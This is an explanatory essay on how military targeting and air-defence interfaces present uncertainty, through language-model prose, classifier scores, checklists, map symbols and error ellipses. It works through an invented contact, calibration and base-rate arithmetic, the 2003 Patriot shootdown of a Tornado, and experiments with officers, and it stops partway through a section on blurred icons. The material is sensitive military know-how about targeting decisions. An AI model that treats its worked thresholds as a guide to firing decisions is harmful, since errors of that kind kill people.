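# Prose, Scores and Track Displays in Military Targeting Interfaces

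## What a targeting interface shows and what the person must judge

A targeting interface is the set of screens through which a person sees a proposed military target, questions it, and approves or rejects it. For decades, computers have given that person map symbols, checklists and classification scores. A score is a number that a classifier (software that sorts objects into categories) attaches to a label. Since 2023, vendors and militaries have added chat interfaces built on language models. An officer can type a question about an aircraft on the map and get a paragraph that recommends a classification or an action and gives reasons. Staff officers have long written this kind of advice for their commanders, but a language model can write it in seconds, which matters when the aircraft may be minutes away.

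Supporters of prose argue that it presents the evidence in an order a busy commander can follow and question, while a bare number or symbol shows no reasoning to question. Critics answer that fluent prose sounds about as confident when the evidence is thin as when it is strong, so readers mistake weak recommendations for strong ones.

### From radar echo to decision

Air defence at sea is a useful example because engineers have publicly described its screens. A radar sends out pulses and registers echoes, and a single echo might be an aircraft, a flock of birds or noise. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* (Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, 1994) describes how a US warship of the time processed these echoes. Software matched repeated detections and joined them into a track, which recorded one object's position, altitude, speed and heading over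 time. Ships exchanged tracks so that everyone worked from one picture, which often stretched beyond 300 nautical miles and could hold more than 100 aircraft at once. The system used each track's measurements and other information to identify it, then drew it as a symbol on a flat map.

Altitude did not fit on the symbol, so an officer had to "hook" the track, selecting it with a trackball and pressing a button to call up a text readout. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing or diving, the officer had to keep watching the readout for changes. Even on these older displays, then, an officer learned different facts from glancing at the map than from reading the text for a few seconds.

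Newer systems put more software between the track and the person. A classifier may score the track, and another program may turn the score and other data into a recommendation. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes decision support systems that pool sensor reports, intelligence, weather and logistics data, then generate different output for different users. An air defender gets the airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units available to intercept them. An officer directing artillery for an army corps gets likely threats, their priority and the units best able to engage them. Automation resumes after a human approves, so the approval screen is one of the last places where a person can catch a mistake. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, passes target data and fire orders straight to artillery units.

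The person's final decision may be something other than to fire. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US doctrine for air defence, decision makers receive a labelled track and judge how serious the threat is. They then either assign forces to intercept or engage it, or tell units that a friendly aircraft is passing through.

Analysts and watch officers need different things from these screens. An analyst usually works further from the moment of firing and checks whether intelligence supports a label. A watch officer runs the live picture and has to read each aircraft's behaviour, know which defences are ready, act, and then check whether the action worked. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes a typical combat information center, the room from which a warship's crew fights, as having more than 20 consoles and up to eight interface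 formats. The crew copied critical data by hand onto a whiteboard or notepad, while also listening to voice traffic and writing situation reports.

A commander often sees less of the raw picture than either of them. St. John, Callan and colleagues (2000), in *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, write that battle staffs condense the available information into one or more courses of action and deliberately leave out the uncertainty to keep them simple and clear. This matters for the argument over chat interfaces because a model's paragraph may replace a staff summary that already left out the uncertainty.

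### What it is, how sure anyone can be, and whether to act

A person who clicks "approve" on a target has made three judgements that US doctrine treats separately, though a screen can easily make them look like one.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define identification as determining "the friendly or hostile character of an unknown detected contact". Positive identification relies on physical evidence, such as a visual sighting or a reply to IFF ("identification friend or foe", a coded radio exchange). Under procedural identification, an aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times counts as friendly, and one that doesn't may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Crews can also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, a method the doctrine compares to "guilt by association". One hostile symbol on a map might therefore be based on a pilot's sighting, and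 the one beside it on a missed turn.

Combat identification deals with how sure anyone can be about an object. It means characterising the object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision". (The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes that the 2023 edition of the doctrine changed one word in this definition, from "attaining" to "achieving".) The doctrine's discussion of "enough" gives no number. Instead, the commander balances confidence in the identification against the risk of getting it wrong. In the doctrine's example of a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, some perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may accept weaker identification, and more risk of hitting friendly aircraft, so that nothing gets through. The same evidence might not be enough when the threat is lower.

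The decision to act depends on authority as well as evidence. Commit authority allows an officer to prepare, for example by sending a fighter to intercept, while engagement authority allows an officer to order the attack. Even when one unit holds both, the decision to engage is separate under the doctrine. A commander may delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority, to prevent a junior headquarters from accidentally escalating a conflict.

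Some arithmetic shows why confidence cannot settle the question of action. Let p be the probability that an aircraft is hostile, L the harm if a hostile aircraft gets through, and W the harm of shooting down one that is not hostile, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did to an Iranian airliner in 1988. If nothing else mattered, firing would carry the smaller expected harm whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × W.

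With L and W equal, the threshold is 0.5, and a contact at 0.72 exceeds it. If W is three times L, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the same contact falls below it. This calculation leaves out that a crew can try a radio warning first, that a missile can miss, and that the rules of engagement may forbid a shot even above the threshold. The classifier supplies at most an estimate of p, so people must judge everything else.

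### One contact in four formats

In an invented example, a warship is patrolling a strait when an aircraft, labeled track 4127, appears 42 nautical miles away. It is heading for the ship at 360 knots and will be overhead in seven minutes. It is flying level at 14,000 feet, nine miles outside the nearest commercial air route, and has not answered IFF. The ship's receivers have no usable reading of any radar it may be carrying. The software recommends classifying the aircraft as hostile, and nobody aboard knows whether that is right.

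As a score, the recommendation fits on one line: hostile 0.72.

The map shows the aircraft as a red symbol with a short line pointing towards the ship. A shaded ellipse around the symbol, three nautical miles long and one wide, has a 90% chance of containing the aircraft's true position.

As a checklist it has five items, all of them based on cues that Liebhaber and Feher list for Navy threat assessment:

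- No valid IFF reply: met
- Outside commercial air routes: met
- Closing on own ship: met
- Descending towards own ship: not met
- Military radar emissions: unknown

As advisory prose it might read like this:

> The recommended classification for track 4127 is hostile. The aircraft is 42 nautical miles out and closing on own ship at 360 knots. It has not answered IFF interrogation and is flying nine miles outside the nearest commercial airlane, which an airliner would have little reason to do. It has held 14,000 feet, but an attacker could release a weapon from that height. Radar emissions remain unidentified. This behaviour is consistent with a hostile approach, and an innocent explanation is unlikely.

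| Format | What it states | What it implies | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | A label and a number | That about 72 in 100 such contacts are hostile, and that the second decimal place means something | The evidence, the missing radar reading, the other labels the classifier considered |
| Map symbol with ellipse | Position, heading, and how precisely the ship knows the position | That the ellipse covers all the doubt there is | Confidence in the label, the reasons for it, and altitude until someone selects the track |
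| Checklist | Which conditions hold, which one fails, which one nobody could check | That the items count equally, so three out of five is a majority | The weight of each item, any cue not on the list, an overall probability |
| Paragraph | The recommendation, the main facts, and how they bear on it | That these facts produced the recommendation, and that someone weighed them fairly | The number behind "unlikely", the best case for an airliner, the surrounding traffic |

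The ellipse is the easiest of these to misread. It shows uncertainty about the aircraft's position, and the crew could locate the aircraft precisely without learning anything about who is flying it. Outlines can also be misread. Under *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US Army standard for air-defence symbols, a hostile or unknown track gets a solid outline once the unit can engage it. A newcomer could easily take the solid line to mean that the track's identity is certain.

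The trouble with the paragraph is how it words and connects the facts. The checklist records the level flight as a plain "not met", while the paragraph adds a "but" and a reason to discount it. The missing radar reading has become "radar emissions remain unidentified", which sounds faintly sinister and could suggest that the ship has detected something. Every statement is defensible, but a careful writer could have used the same facts to make the airliner sound more likely. Prose does not require these choices. The paragraph could have included the 0.72 or opened with the evidence against. It also shows the officer a step in the reasoning to disagree with, which the score and the symbol cannot do.

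None of the four formats shows whether the officer should fire. The word "hostile" comes closest, but its meaning can change during a campaign. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have the force commander approve each label's criteria and meaning, and the orders that state those meanings can be revised. An officer may therefore be allowed to do more in response to the same red symbol one week than the week before.

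### Terms for judging the formats

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often the contacts given those scores are hostile. Of 100 contacts that it scores at 0.72 hostile, about 72 are hostile. In symbols, P(hostile | score = s) = s for every score s. Nobody can check this on one contact, such as Track 4127, because a score of 0.72 is compatible with the contact being hostile or not.

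Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate correct recommendations from wrong ones. For example, a system discriminates well if it gives most of its correct recommendations 0.9 and most of its wrong ones 0.6. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

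A system can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose 72% of the contacts in a stretch of water are hostile, and a classifier labels every one of them "hostile 0.72". The classifier is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the identical scores don't help an officer pick out the mistakes. Both terms also apply to people. When an officer says how much they trust a recommendation, a researcher can score that stated confidence in the same way.

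Overreliance is accepting machine advice when it is wrong. If track 4127 is an airliner with a broken transponder and the watch officer accepts the machine's "hostile" classification, the officer has over-relied. Identifying overreliance requires knowing what the contact actually was. A high rate of agreement with the machine is not enough, because the machine may have been right. Rejecting good advice is the opposite error, and in air defence it can also kill people.

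St. John and colleagues adapt an account of situation awareness from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. It has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For track 4127, an officer perceives a silent aircraft at 14,000 feet, understands that it could be an attacker or an airliner with a fault, and anticipates that it will be overhead in seven minutes. The case for prose mostly concerns understanding. A map shows position and heading at a glance, and an officer who spends twenty seconds of those seven minutes reading a paragraph may understand one aircraft better but miss a change in another.

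## Classification scores and what a number can tell

An officer can read "hostile 0.72" in about a second, which is much of the appeal of a score. How much the officer learns from it depends on how engineers built the classifier, which contacts they checked it against, and whether the ship's surroundings resemble those in their data.

### From measurements to a score

A classifier starts from measurements, such as a track's speed, altitude and IFF replies, or the pixels of an image. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the measurements through layers of adjustable weights and end with a raw number for each label. During training, software adjusts the weights until the network mostly gives the right label on examples whose answers people already know. For a choice between "hostile" and "not hostile", a standard formula then squeezes the raw number, z, into the range from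 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If z is 0.94, the score is 0.72. The formula guarantees only that the score is between 0 and 1, so the share of contacts with this score that are hostile may not be 72 in 100. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that neural networks tend to be overconfident. They give the example of a forecaster that predicts a 90% chance of rain on certain days, when it rains on only 70% of them.

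Engineers correct this with a separate set of examples whose true labels they know. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides z by one number chosen to make the scores fit those examples. If that number is 2, track 4127 drops from 0.72 to 0.62. The ranking of contacts stays the same, so the correction does not improve discrimination. Isotonic regression is more flexible and maps raw scores to the frequencies in the examples, requiring only that a higher raw score never gets a lower result. It can correct more irregular distortions, but with few examples it also fits random variation in the sample.

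To measure the result, engineers sort predictions into n bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of predictions that were right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|.

Nizri and colleagues trained a network on Australian weather records and applied isotonic regression. Calibration error fell from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, while accuracy barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%.

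That dataset held 145,461 daily records, each with a known outcome. A navy will probably have far fewer contacts with confirmed identities. Suppose it has 20 past contacts that scored near 0.72. Even if the true hostile rate for such contacts is exactly 72%, the rate among 20 of them will typically be off by about ten points. Reducing the typical error to one point takes about 2,000 contacts. Without that much data, the second decimal place in 0.72 is false precision, and "roughly two in three, perhaps four in five" would be a fairer reading.

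### Thresholds and near misses

Most screens show a label or a coloured symbol, so somebody has to choose the score at which a contact is marked "hostile". With a threshold of 0.70, track 4127 turns red at 0.72 and looks identical to a contact at 0.99. A contact at 0.69 stays another colour, although its score is almost the same as track 4127's. If track 4127's score shifts by a few hundredths as new radar returns arrive, its symbol may switch back and forth between colours even though the aircraft's behaviour hasn't changed.

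Lowering the threshold catches more hostile contacts but also mislabels more innocent ones as hostile. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A commander should make that judgment, but a programmer may have set the threshold months earlier.

Lowering a threshold can also add thousands of people to a target list. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that software called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The number of people it marked changed with the threshold and reached 37,000. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

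A score of 80 on a scale from 1 to 100 means an 80% chance that someone is a militant only if the scores have been checked against people whose status was known. The officers described a different check, on several hundred people Lavender had already marked, which found the software right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The 90% is an average over everyone marked. People just above the cut-off were presumably misidentified more often than people near 100, and lowering the cut-off would add more of these lower-scoring people.

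### How the share of hostile contacts changes a label

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of hostile contacts "hostile" and also gives that label to 5% of the others. How far an officer should believe the label depends on a third quantity, the base rate, which is the share of all contacts that are hostile. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate:

P(hostile | label "hostile") = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

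Here is the same classifier facing 10,000 contacts in three different places:

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Hostile contacts labelled "hostile" | Other contacts labelled "hostile" | How often the label is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |

The classifier performs equally well in every row. In the last row, there are so many innocent aircraft that 5% of them outnumber all the hostile aircraft.

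A calibrated score has the same problem. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on exercise data in which half the contacts were hostile, and the ship then sails into a strait where 2% are. A score of 0.72 corresponds to odds of 0.72 to 0.28, or about 2.6 to 1. In the exercise there was one other contact for each hostile one, and in the strait there are 49, so the odds shrink by a factor of 49 to about 0.05 to 1. Track 4127's chance of being hostile is then about 5%, while the screen still shows 0.72. This assumes that hostile and innocent aircraft each behave as they did in the exercise. Engineers can correct the score with one line of code, but they need a decent estimate of the new base rate, which perhaps nobody has in the first days of a war.

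The US Army's Patriot air-defence system faced an extreme version of this problem in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. In two other incidents, Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. On those counts, two of the eleven engagements (18%) were mistakes, even though there was only one mistake per 20,500 or so friendly flights. The error rate per observation was lower still, because 60 Patriot units could each see many of the same flights, and the Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft.

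Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that coalition forces quickly won control of the air, so batteries built to face large numbers of missiles mostly tracked allied planes.

### One wrong label in Kuwait

One of the two aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, which a Patriot battery shot down on 22 March 2003 as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software compared each track's flight profile and other characteristics, including any missing IFF reply, with a list of criteria. When a track met them, the software showed the crew a symbol rather than a score like 0.72.

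According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the narrower threat from Iraq. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply, and had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

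The crew could not tell from the symbol how loosely the track fitted the category. A score that fell from one second to the next might have given them a reason to hold fire, but a badly calibrated score could just as easily have stayed at 0.95 for the whole minute.

The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because a missing reply counts heavily against an aircraft only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises.

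The crew had little information besides the symbol. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had spent little time learning to recognise false alarms. The Army's chief of air defence artillery later worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation, which a heavy missile attack would demand, was a poor match for this war, and asked for more operator control. That assessment of the mismatch seems right to me, but more control would have helped this crew only if they also had better information than the symbol.

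### New conditions and missing reasons

A classifier can also fail because the objects themselves look different. Neural networks depend heavily on their training data, and their performance "can quickly degrade" when the real world differs from it (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 2026). The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) repeats a report that in 2024 the algorithms in the US military's Maven Smart System correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and only 30% of the time in snow.

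Those figures are now too old to be a good guide to the software that US forces used against Iran in 2026. Even in 2024 they were incomplete, because they did not include a false-alarm rate. Suppose 2% of the vehicles in an area are tanks and the software finds 60% of them. If it also mistakes 5% of other vehicles for tanks, a "tank" label is right about 20% of the time. If it mistakes only 0.1% of them, the label is right about 92% of the time. Software described as "60% accurate" could fit either case, so an analyst also needs to know the false-alarm rate to decide whether to believe a label.

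Snow can make a classifier less accurate without lowering its scores. A network can give high scores to images unlike any in its training data, so an analyst might see a score of 0.9 both on a clear day and in a blizzard.

An operator cannot inspect the reasoning behind a bare classification score. Suppose a warship's display gives track 4127, an aircraft, a score of 0.72 for being hostile, and the watch officer then learns from another ship that the aircraft reported a broken transponder an hour ago. The officer should discount the score heavily if it rests mainly on the missing IFF reply, but less if it rests mainly on the aircraft's course and speed. With only the number to go on, the officer has to guess how much to lower it.

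### What people do with a displayed figure

Even a good number is useless if people ignore it, and harmful if they rely on it in the wrong cases. It matters a lot whether the number varies from case to case, because a single overall reliability figure can't separate likely correct answers from likely errors. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter studied a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence and its recent trend matched their trust to the aid's performance better than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Icing develops over minutes, much as an air track does, so a trend line seems worth trying in air defence. But a pilot can feel whether the aircraft is responding, while a watch officer may get no feedback until after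 the missile has launched.

People also seem to give a number more weight when they cannot see well for themselves. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports an experiment that put 36 active-duty US soldiers in a virtual street and analysed data from 29. A figure in uniform walked towards them from 50 or 75 metres away, and they had to identify it as friendly or enemy by its camouflage. In some blocks of trials they saw only a box around the figure. In others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed a threat estimate from 0 to 100, which became more accurate as the figure approached.

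The estimates made little difference to the overall error rate, but they did seem to change how soldiers judged distant figures in unmixed, clearly friendly or enemy camouflage. With the plain box, about 18% of "enemy" calls on these figures were wrong, against 38% of "friendly" calls, a gap the researchers attribute to a trained caution about shooting friends. With the dots, the rates were 33% and 37%, so the caution had largely disappeared. The researchers read this as greater trust in the estimate. However, accuracy did not visibly improve, and wrong "enemy" calls are the ones that kill friendly soldiers. The evidence is thin because the researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" calls within each display and did not directly test the rise from 18% to 33%. Soldiers also answered in 3.3 seconds on average, in a game that awarded points.

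Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no statistically significant influence of this kind when 81 Australian officer cadets watched video clips and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had text labels, right or wrong, describing what the software had supposedly recognised, without a score. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the last 27 cadets, and again found no significant effect. With so few people in that round, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

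Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the cadets trusted their own eyes, and that a warning beforehand about incorrect labels may have discouraged them from relying on the labels. Yet in one set of clear clips, the fitted model implies that cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle, but only about 29% when the person held a camera. Accurate labels could have improved their choices considerably but, on average, did not. Watch officers may behave differently, since they cannot directly see an aircraft 42 miles away and depend on the screen for nearly everything.

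Better calibration alone does not change what people do, at least if they are untrained. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 online workers rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers, who saw each borrower's details, made a decision, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their decision. Each person saw one version of the scores across 20 cases. Decisions followed calibrated scores about as closely as uncalibrated ones, and reported trust hardly differed.

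Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers deliberately distorted the calibrated scores. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the system displays 90% when the calibrated probability is 80%. This may be harmless when people are planning a picnic, but on a targeting interface it would invalidate the calculation from the previous section, because a commander would be comparing an inflated probability with the threshold. The experiment also measured how closely people followed the predictions, which is useful only if the predictions are worth following.

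Nizri and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which displaying a model's confidence helped people match their trust to the model but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. A person can improve on the model only with information the model lacks. A low score can prompt a watch officer to look again, which is valuable if the officer can make a radio call or check another sensor, but otherwise the officer can only guess.

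Experts may barely use scores when they have other cues. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams alongside AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, each team gave an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. One of the researchers coded the reasons that teams gave on video for revising their answers. Agreement between the agents accounted for 54.8% of these decisions and the players' own knowledge for 35.0%. Confidence scores accounted for 2.2%, and teams that followed them were right 52.3% of the time, though that figure is based on few decisions.

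The players had good reason to neglect the scores. Different people had built the agents, and one agent's 90% did not mean the same as another's. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. The same problem could arise on a warship if a classifier that uses radar tracks disagrees about an aircraft with one that uses camera images. Unless engineers have calibrated both for the conditions the ship is in, the officer has no good reason to prefer a classification scored 0.93 to one scored 0.87.

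## Maps and tracks, and how they show uncertainty

An air-defence officer usually has more than one aircraft to judge. The score "hostile 0.72" leaves out where track 4127 is, whether it has just turned, and which of the forty other aircraft on the screen are closer to the ship. The officer can see all of that on a map in a second or two. But most map symbols have the same sharp edges whether the crew knows a great deal about an aircraft or almost nothing.

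### How a symbol describes a track

The US armed services share one standard for these symbols, the Department of Defense (DOD) publication *Joint Military Symbology*. The current edition is from 2022. The 2014 edition sets out the basic parts of a symbol. A frame shows the track's identity through its shape and colour: red for hostile or suspect, yellow for unknown, green for neutral, and cyan for friend or assumed friend. An icon inside the frame shows the type of object, such as a helicopter. Text around the frame can add altitude, speed and IFF codes.

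Other marks show motion. A history trail is a row of dots at the track's earlier positions. A bend in the row means a turn, and if the dots are evenly spaced in time, wide gaps mean a fast aircraft. A speed leader is a line that extends from the symbol in the direction of travel, and its length depends on speed. In DOD's example for aircraft, the line is a quarter of an inch long below 300 knots, half an inch from 300 to 600, and three quarters of an inch above 600. Track 4127, at 360 knots, would get the half-inch line and would keep it while accelerating to 590 knots. An officer could see the direction at a glance but would need the trail or the text to notice the 230-knot increase.

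Some symbols mark a place where no sensor has detected anything. When reports stop arriving, software can use dead reckoning, which moves the symbol along at the last known course and speed. Under DOD's rules, the symbol's frame still has the "present" status, as it would for an object at a reported position. A dotted line back to the last reported position can warn the officer that the current one is calculated. DOD also describes a more cautious mark, a dotted circle around the last reported position that shows how far the object could have gone at top speed in any direction. For an aircraft capable of 600 knots, that circle would have a radius of ten nautical miles after one minute, but the dead-reckoned symbol itself would not show this range of possible positions.

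The frame's outline is used to show two kinds of doubt. A dashed outline normally means that the object's position is planned, anticipated or only suspected. But suspect and assumed-friend tracks also have a broken outline, in alternating black and white, because their identity is in doubt. DOD's rule is to leave the position status off these tracks, so if the crew doubts both what an object is and where it is, the outline shows only the doubt about identity.

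### The error ellipse

Displays have a better-developed way of showing uncertainty about position, which DOD calls the area of uncertainty. Its shape depends on what the sensor can measure. A receiver that detects only a signal's direction produces a line, while a radar, which also measures distance, usually produces an ellipse.

The ellipse is often long and thin because radar tends to measure distance more precisely than direction. At 42 nautical miles, a one-degree error in direction moves the plotted position sideways by about 0.7 miles. At ten miles the same error moves it by less than 0.2 miles, so the ellipse shrinks as the aircraft approaches.

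Suppose the errors along the ellipse's two axes are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Call their standard deviations, which measure the typical size of an error, σ₁ and σ₂. An ellipse that reaches k standard deviations from its centre along each axis contains every position (x, y) for which

(x/σ₁)² + (y/σ₂)² ≤ k².

Adding up the probability over that area gives the chance that the aircraft is inside:

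P = 1 − exp(−k²/2).

The ellipse around track 4127 was three nautical miles long and one wide, with a 90% chance of containing the aircraft. That corresponds to standard deviations of about 0.70 and 0.23 miles. The same measurements could produce any of these ellipses:

| k | Chance that the aircraft is inside | Size for track 4127, in nautical miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% | 1.4 by 0.5 |
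| 2 | 86% | 2.8 by 0.9 |
| 2.15 | 90% | 3.0 by 1.0 |
| 2.45 | 95% | 3.4 by 1.1 |
| 3.03 | 99% | 4.2 by 1.4 |

Readers who know a little statistics may misread the first two rows. Along a single line, 68% of normally distributed errors fall within one standard deviation and 95% within two. On a map, the corresponding ellipses contain only 39% and 86%, because the aircraft can be outside the ellipse in either of two dimensions. The legend needs to state the percentage, because an officer who takes a one-standard-deviation ellipse for a 68% ellipse will be too confident about the position, and one who takes it for a 95% ellipse will be far too confident.

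Even a correctly labelled ellipse depends on its assumptions. If the radar is misaligned, the whole ellipse is in the wrong place. An ellipse that stays at the last report also soon stops being useful. At 360 knots, track 4127 covers three miles, the full length of its ellipse, in thirty seconds.

Doubt about position can also make the label "hostile" less reliable. Part of the case against track 4127 is that it is nine miles outside the nearest commercial air route. An ellipse three miles long does not put that in doubt. If the aircraft appeared to be only one mile outside, and the long axis pointed towards the route, there would be roughly an 8% chance that it was inside, but a checklist would still mark "outside commercial air routes" as met. The problem is worse when aircraft cross. If their ellipses overlap, software may attach a new radar echo to the wrong track, and an airliner can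 then be shown in a fighter's red frame.

### Experiments with submarine officers

Much of the evidence on displaying uncertainty comes from submarines, where it is hard to determine the position of other vessels. A submarine mostly listens, because a sonar pulse would reveal it. Listening gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the crew must work out the distance from how the direction changes over time.

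In *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994) had 16 experienced submarine officers act as commanders in eight simulated scenarios. The officers were shown uncertainty either in words or as an ellipse on the display. The researchers also varied how noisy the ocean was and how well the system modelled it. The ellipse led to better distance estimates only when the noise was high and the model was right. The officers' confidence did not reliably differ between formats.

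Those limits make sense, because a quiet ocean leaves less uncertainty to convey and words may do well enough. When the model of the ocean is wrong, the ellipse is wrong too, and drawing it clearly doesn't help. Later papers sometimes overstate the result by citing the experiment as evidence that graphics are better in general.

In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013) asked fifteen officers who taught at the US Submarine School to decide when they knew a contact's position well enough to launch a torpedo. Each officer completed two scenarios, one with the alternative solutions shown in a table and one with them shown spatially. The officers' shots would have hit 80% of the time with the spatial display and 62% with the table. The gain came almost entirely from the eight officers who did not teach the relevant skills. Their hit rate with the spatial display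 was 75%, close to the seven experts' average of 84% across both displays.

The statistics behind this result look shaky. Fifteen officers with two scenarios each make 30 outcomes, but the paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, which make 37. It also reports a chi-square value of 6.5 for the difference between displays. An ordinary chi-square test on rates of 80% and 62%, with so few trials, gives less than 2, well below the 3.84 normally needed for statistical significance. The researchers also say the spatial display contained somewhat more information than the table, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The experiment suggests that a picture helps people who lack practice, but it is weak evidence for any particular effect size.

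Kirschenbaum and colleagues attribute the advantage to a match between the display and the problem. A spatial display saves officers from converting numbers into a mental picture when they need to work out where something is. When officers talked aloud, 31% of their remarks with the table showed signs of such mental work, compared with 27% with the spatial display. By the same reasoning, a display of time suits questions about time, and numbers suit calculations.

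That explanation limits how far the results apply to targeting. A submarine officer in these scenarios had one contact, took about ten minutes, and did not have to identify it. A warship's watch officer can usually locate an aircraft well enough but is unsure what it is. The ellipse helps with uncertainty about position, which matters less than uncertainty about identity when deciding whether track 4127 is hostile.

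Designers who use an ellipse must also choose its size. Brolese (2005), in *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments*, gave 24 university students a submarine-hunting task with ellipses of 50%, 75%, 95% or 99%, a plain dot, or a table of numbers. The format made little difference on most measures. However, when students had to state a minimum and maximum distance to the enemy, the 95% and 99% ellipses worked best, based on how often the stated range contained the true distance and how wide the range was. This result modestly favors large ellipses, at least on an uncrowded screen.

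### Remembering where the enemy will go

Military maps also have to show expected movement, which is uncertain even when current positions are not. St. John and colleagues tested four versions of a battle map on 28 Marines. Each version showed nine friendly and 14 enemy units. The first left the Marines to infer where the enemy would be in six hours. The second gave those positions in text boxes. The third used dotted arrows, with notches for the two- and four-hour points, and the fourth outlined everywhere a unit might be. After five minutes, the researchers removed the map and asked the Marines to draw the enemy's current and future positions.

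Marines who had seen arrows recalled the direction of movement better than those who had read text (p = 0.01) or had to infer it (p = 0.02). Those who had seen outlines also recalled direction better than those who had read text (p = 0.05). Arrows led to better recall of distance than text did (p = 0.02), though the overall difference among the four versions was marginal (p = 0.10). No version improved recall of the exact future position, or of the enemy units' type, size and current location.

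St. John and colleagues call the work exploratory and used a lenient test to compare pairs of displays, which makes chance findings more likely. A larger problem is that the analysis probably treated several units recalled by the same Marine as independent observations. With 28 people in four groups, the error term should have 24 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating random variation. The paper reports F(3,68), which implies 72 observations. A Marine who misremembers one unit is likely to misremember others, so the true p-values are probably larger than the reported ones.

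The text was also coded, unlike a staff officer's paragraph. A typical entry gave a unit's grid square and then its movement, such as two kilometres south-southeast or one kilometre east. Decoding this from a box and placing it on a map is hard. A chat interface that described movement in sentences might be somewhat easier to use, but the reader would still have to turn words into directions on a map. The Marines suggested combining the two graphics, because outlines showed where a unit could go and arrows showed where it would probably go and when.

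### Blurred, faded and blended icons

Designers can show how uncertain an identification is by blurring the symbol's edges or making the symbol paler or more transparent. They can also blend two symbols, so that a contact with a 60% chance of being hostile appears as a hostile shape with a fainter friendly one showing through.

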